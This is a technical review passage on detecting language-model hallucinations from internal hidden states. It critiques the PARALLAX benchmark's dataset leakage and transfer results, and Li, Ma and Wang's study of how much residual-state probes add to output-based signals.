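A detector can also exploit the wording of the answers. *PARALLAX* tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. It criticizes four of the datasets, HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical set and a legal set, because the prompts in its experiments contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. To measure how much the text alone reveals, it uses a score based on word overlap between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. This score needs no internal states, and its AUROC is 98% on HaluEval, 89% on the legal set, 71% on the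 medical set and 69% on TruthfulQA.

The paper's own probe, DRIFT, scored 96% on HaluEval in the original format but 62% when the model wrote its responses freely. This DRIFT is a different method from the DRIFT of Bhatnagar and colleagues.

This criticism concerns the format of the prompts, so it doesn't apply to the results of Sharma and colleagues, whose models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA. It also doesn't apply directly to InternalInspector's results on HaluEval, where each prompt contained one answer, but a detector could still score well there by recognizing who wrote the answer.

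The word-overlap score is an imperfect control because it uses the reference answer, which a detector would not have in practice. On HaluBench, whose prompts don't contain the reference answer, the paper gives the score as near 50% in one place and 77% in the results table.

Transfer between the six datasets failed almost completely. When DRIFT was trained on each dataset and tested on the other five, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, the average AUROC over the 30 pairs was 50.4%. Only two pairs exceeded 60%, and the best, training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench, reached 72.5%. Training on the medical set, the legal set or RAGTruth (responses based on retrieved documents) gave only 31–35% on HaluBench. Scores that far below 50% mean that the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but ranked them in reverse. The baseline for these transfers is doubtful,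 because DRIFT's score when trained and tested on HaluEval is 64% in the transfer table but 96% in the main results.

*PARALLAX* compares a detector that reads one layer with two that read several. SAPLMA reads one layer, chosen by cross-validation. DRIFT takes the residual states from four layers between 60% and 85% of the way through the model and uses the differences between them. A simpler version joins the states of upper layers end to end. *PARALLAX* did not test InternalInspector, CLAP, LOTUS or ACT-ViT, so its results don't show how well full-depth detectors would perform. The table shows AUROC averaged over twelve models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

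| Probe | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, one layer | 70.6% | 87.9% |
| DRIFT, differences between layers | 66.9% | 87.9% |
| Several upper layers joined | 71.8% | 88.3% |

Joining layers gains 1.2 points on TruthfulQA and 0.4 on HaluBench. Three quarters of the TruthfulQA gain comes from one model, Qwen3-32B, where the joined version leads by 11 points. This is also the only case where the researchers had to extract the states again at a different precision because of numerical errors. Without it, the average gain is 0.3 points, about the same as in the earlier comparisons of several layers with one.

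On RAGTruth, both SAPLMA and DRIFT scored slightly below 50%. The paper describes this dataset as unsolved and reports that every method scored between 43% and 57%, but its table lists 78% for a method that measures how much the internal states vary between ten sampled responses. That score may be a fluke, but the paper should have discussed it.

### What hidden states add to the model's output

Even a detector that does judge the answer may only provide information we could get more easily in other ways. The text of the answer, the probabilities of its words and the agreement between repeated answers all contain evidence about correctness. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured what residual states add to a detector that already uses these signals.

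They grouped the available evidence into five blocks: the identity of the answer, its length and format, its text, the probabilities and repeated samples, and the prompt. A logistic regression on each block produced a score, and a second logistic regression combined the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a probe on the residual state at 70% of the model's depth, kept everything else the same, and recorded the change in AUROC.

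In one of the two cybersecurity tasks, which is open-ended, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and supplies its catalog number. Li and colleagues count a response as wrong if it contains a number that doesn't exist, so an existing number for the wrong weakness is not counted as wrong. The other task is multiple choice. In the table, the multiple-choice baseline includes the model's full response.

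| Model | Task | Output signals | Residual state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Catalog numbers | 98.9% | 94.4% | 99.1% | 0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Catalog numbers | 97.1% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | 82.2% | 82.9% | 85.0% | 2.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 76.9% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 3.9 points |

The residual state gives an AUROC of 94%, but the output signals reach 99% without it. Li and colleagues conclude that a probe's score alone doesn't establish its added value.

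The gains look very different on the two tasks, mostly because the catalog task leaves so little room for improvement. The residual state closes 14–17% of the remaining gap to 100% in all four rows. In the LayerMix experiments, going from one layer to five closed about 5% of the gap. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the first layer seems to help much more than the next four combined.

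The gain depends on both the strength of the baseline and the type of probe. When Li and colleagues added Llama's full response to the multiple-choice baseline, the gain from the residual state fell from 6.0 points to 3.9. Llama tends to explain its choice, and the explanation already contained some of what the probe had contributed. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network cut the gain from 2.9 points to 0.5.

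The catalog task also has a version of the overlap problem. Li and colleagues kept all responses to one prompt on the same side of the split, but the same invented number can appear in responses to different prompts. A classifier given only the catalog numbers in Qwen's responses reaches 98.3%, presumably in part because it memorized which numbers were fake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show how well the detectors would handle numbers absent from the training set.

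This experiment used one layer, so it doesn't rule out a larger gain from reading all of them. Li and colleagues also note that Orgad and colleagues, who used single-layer probes too, found that on new datasets the probes did little better than the model's output scores alone. A detector that reads every layer has to improve on a single-layer probe and, on unfamiliar questions, on the model's output probabilities.
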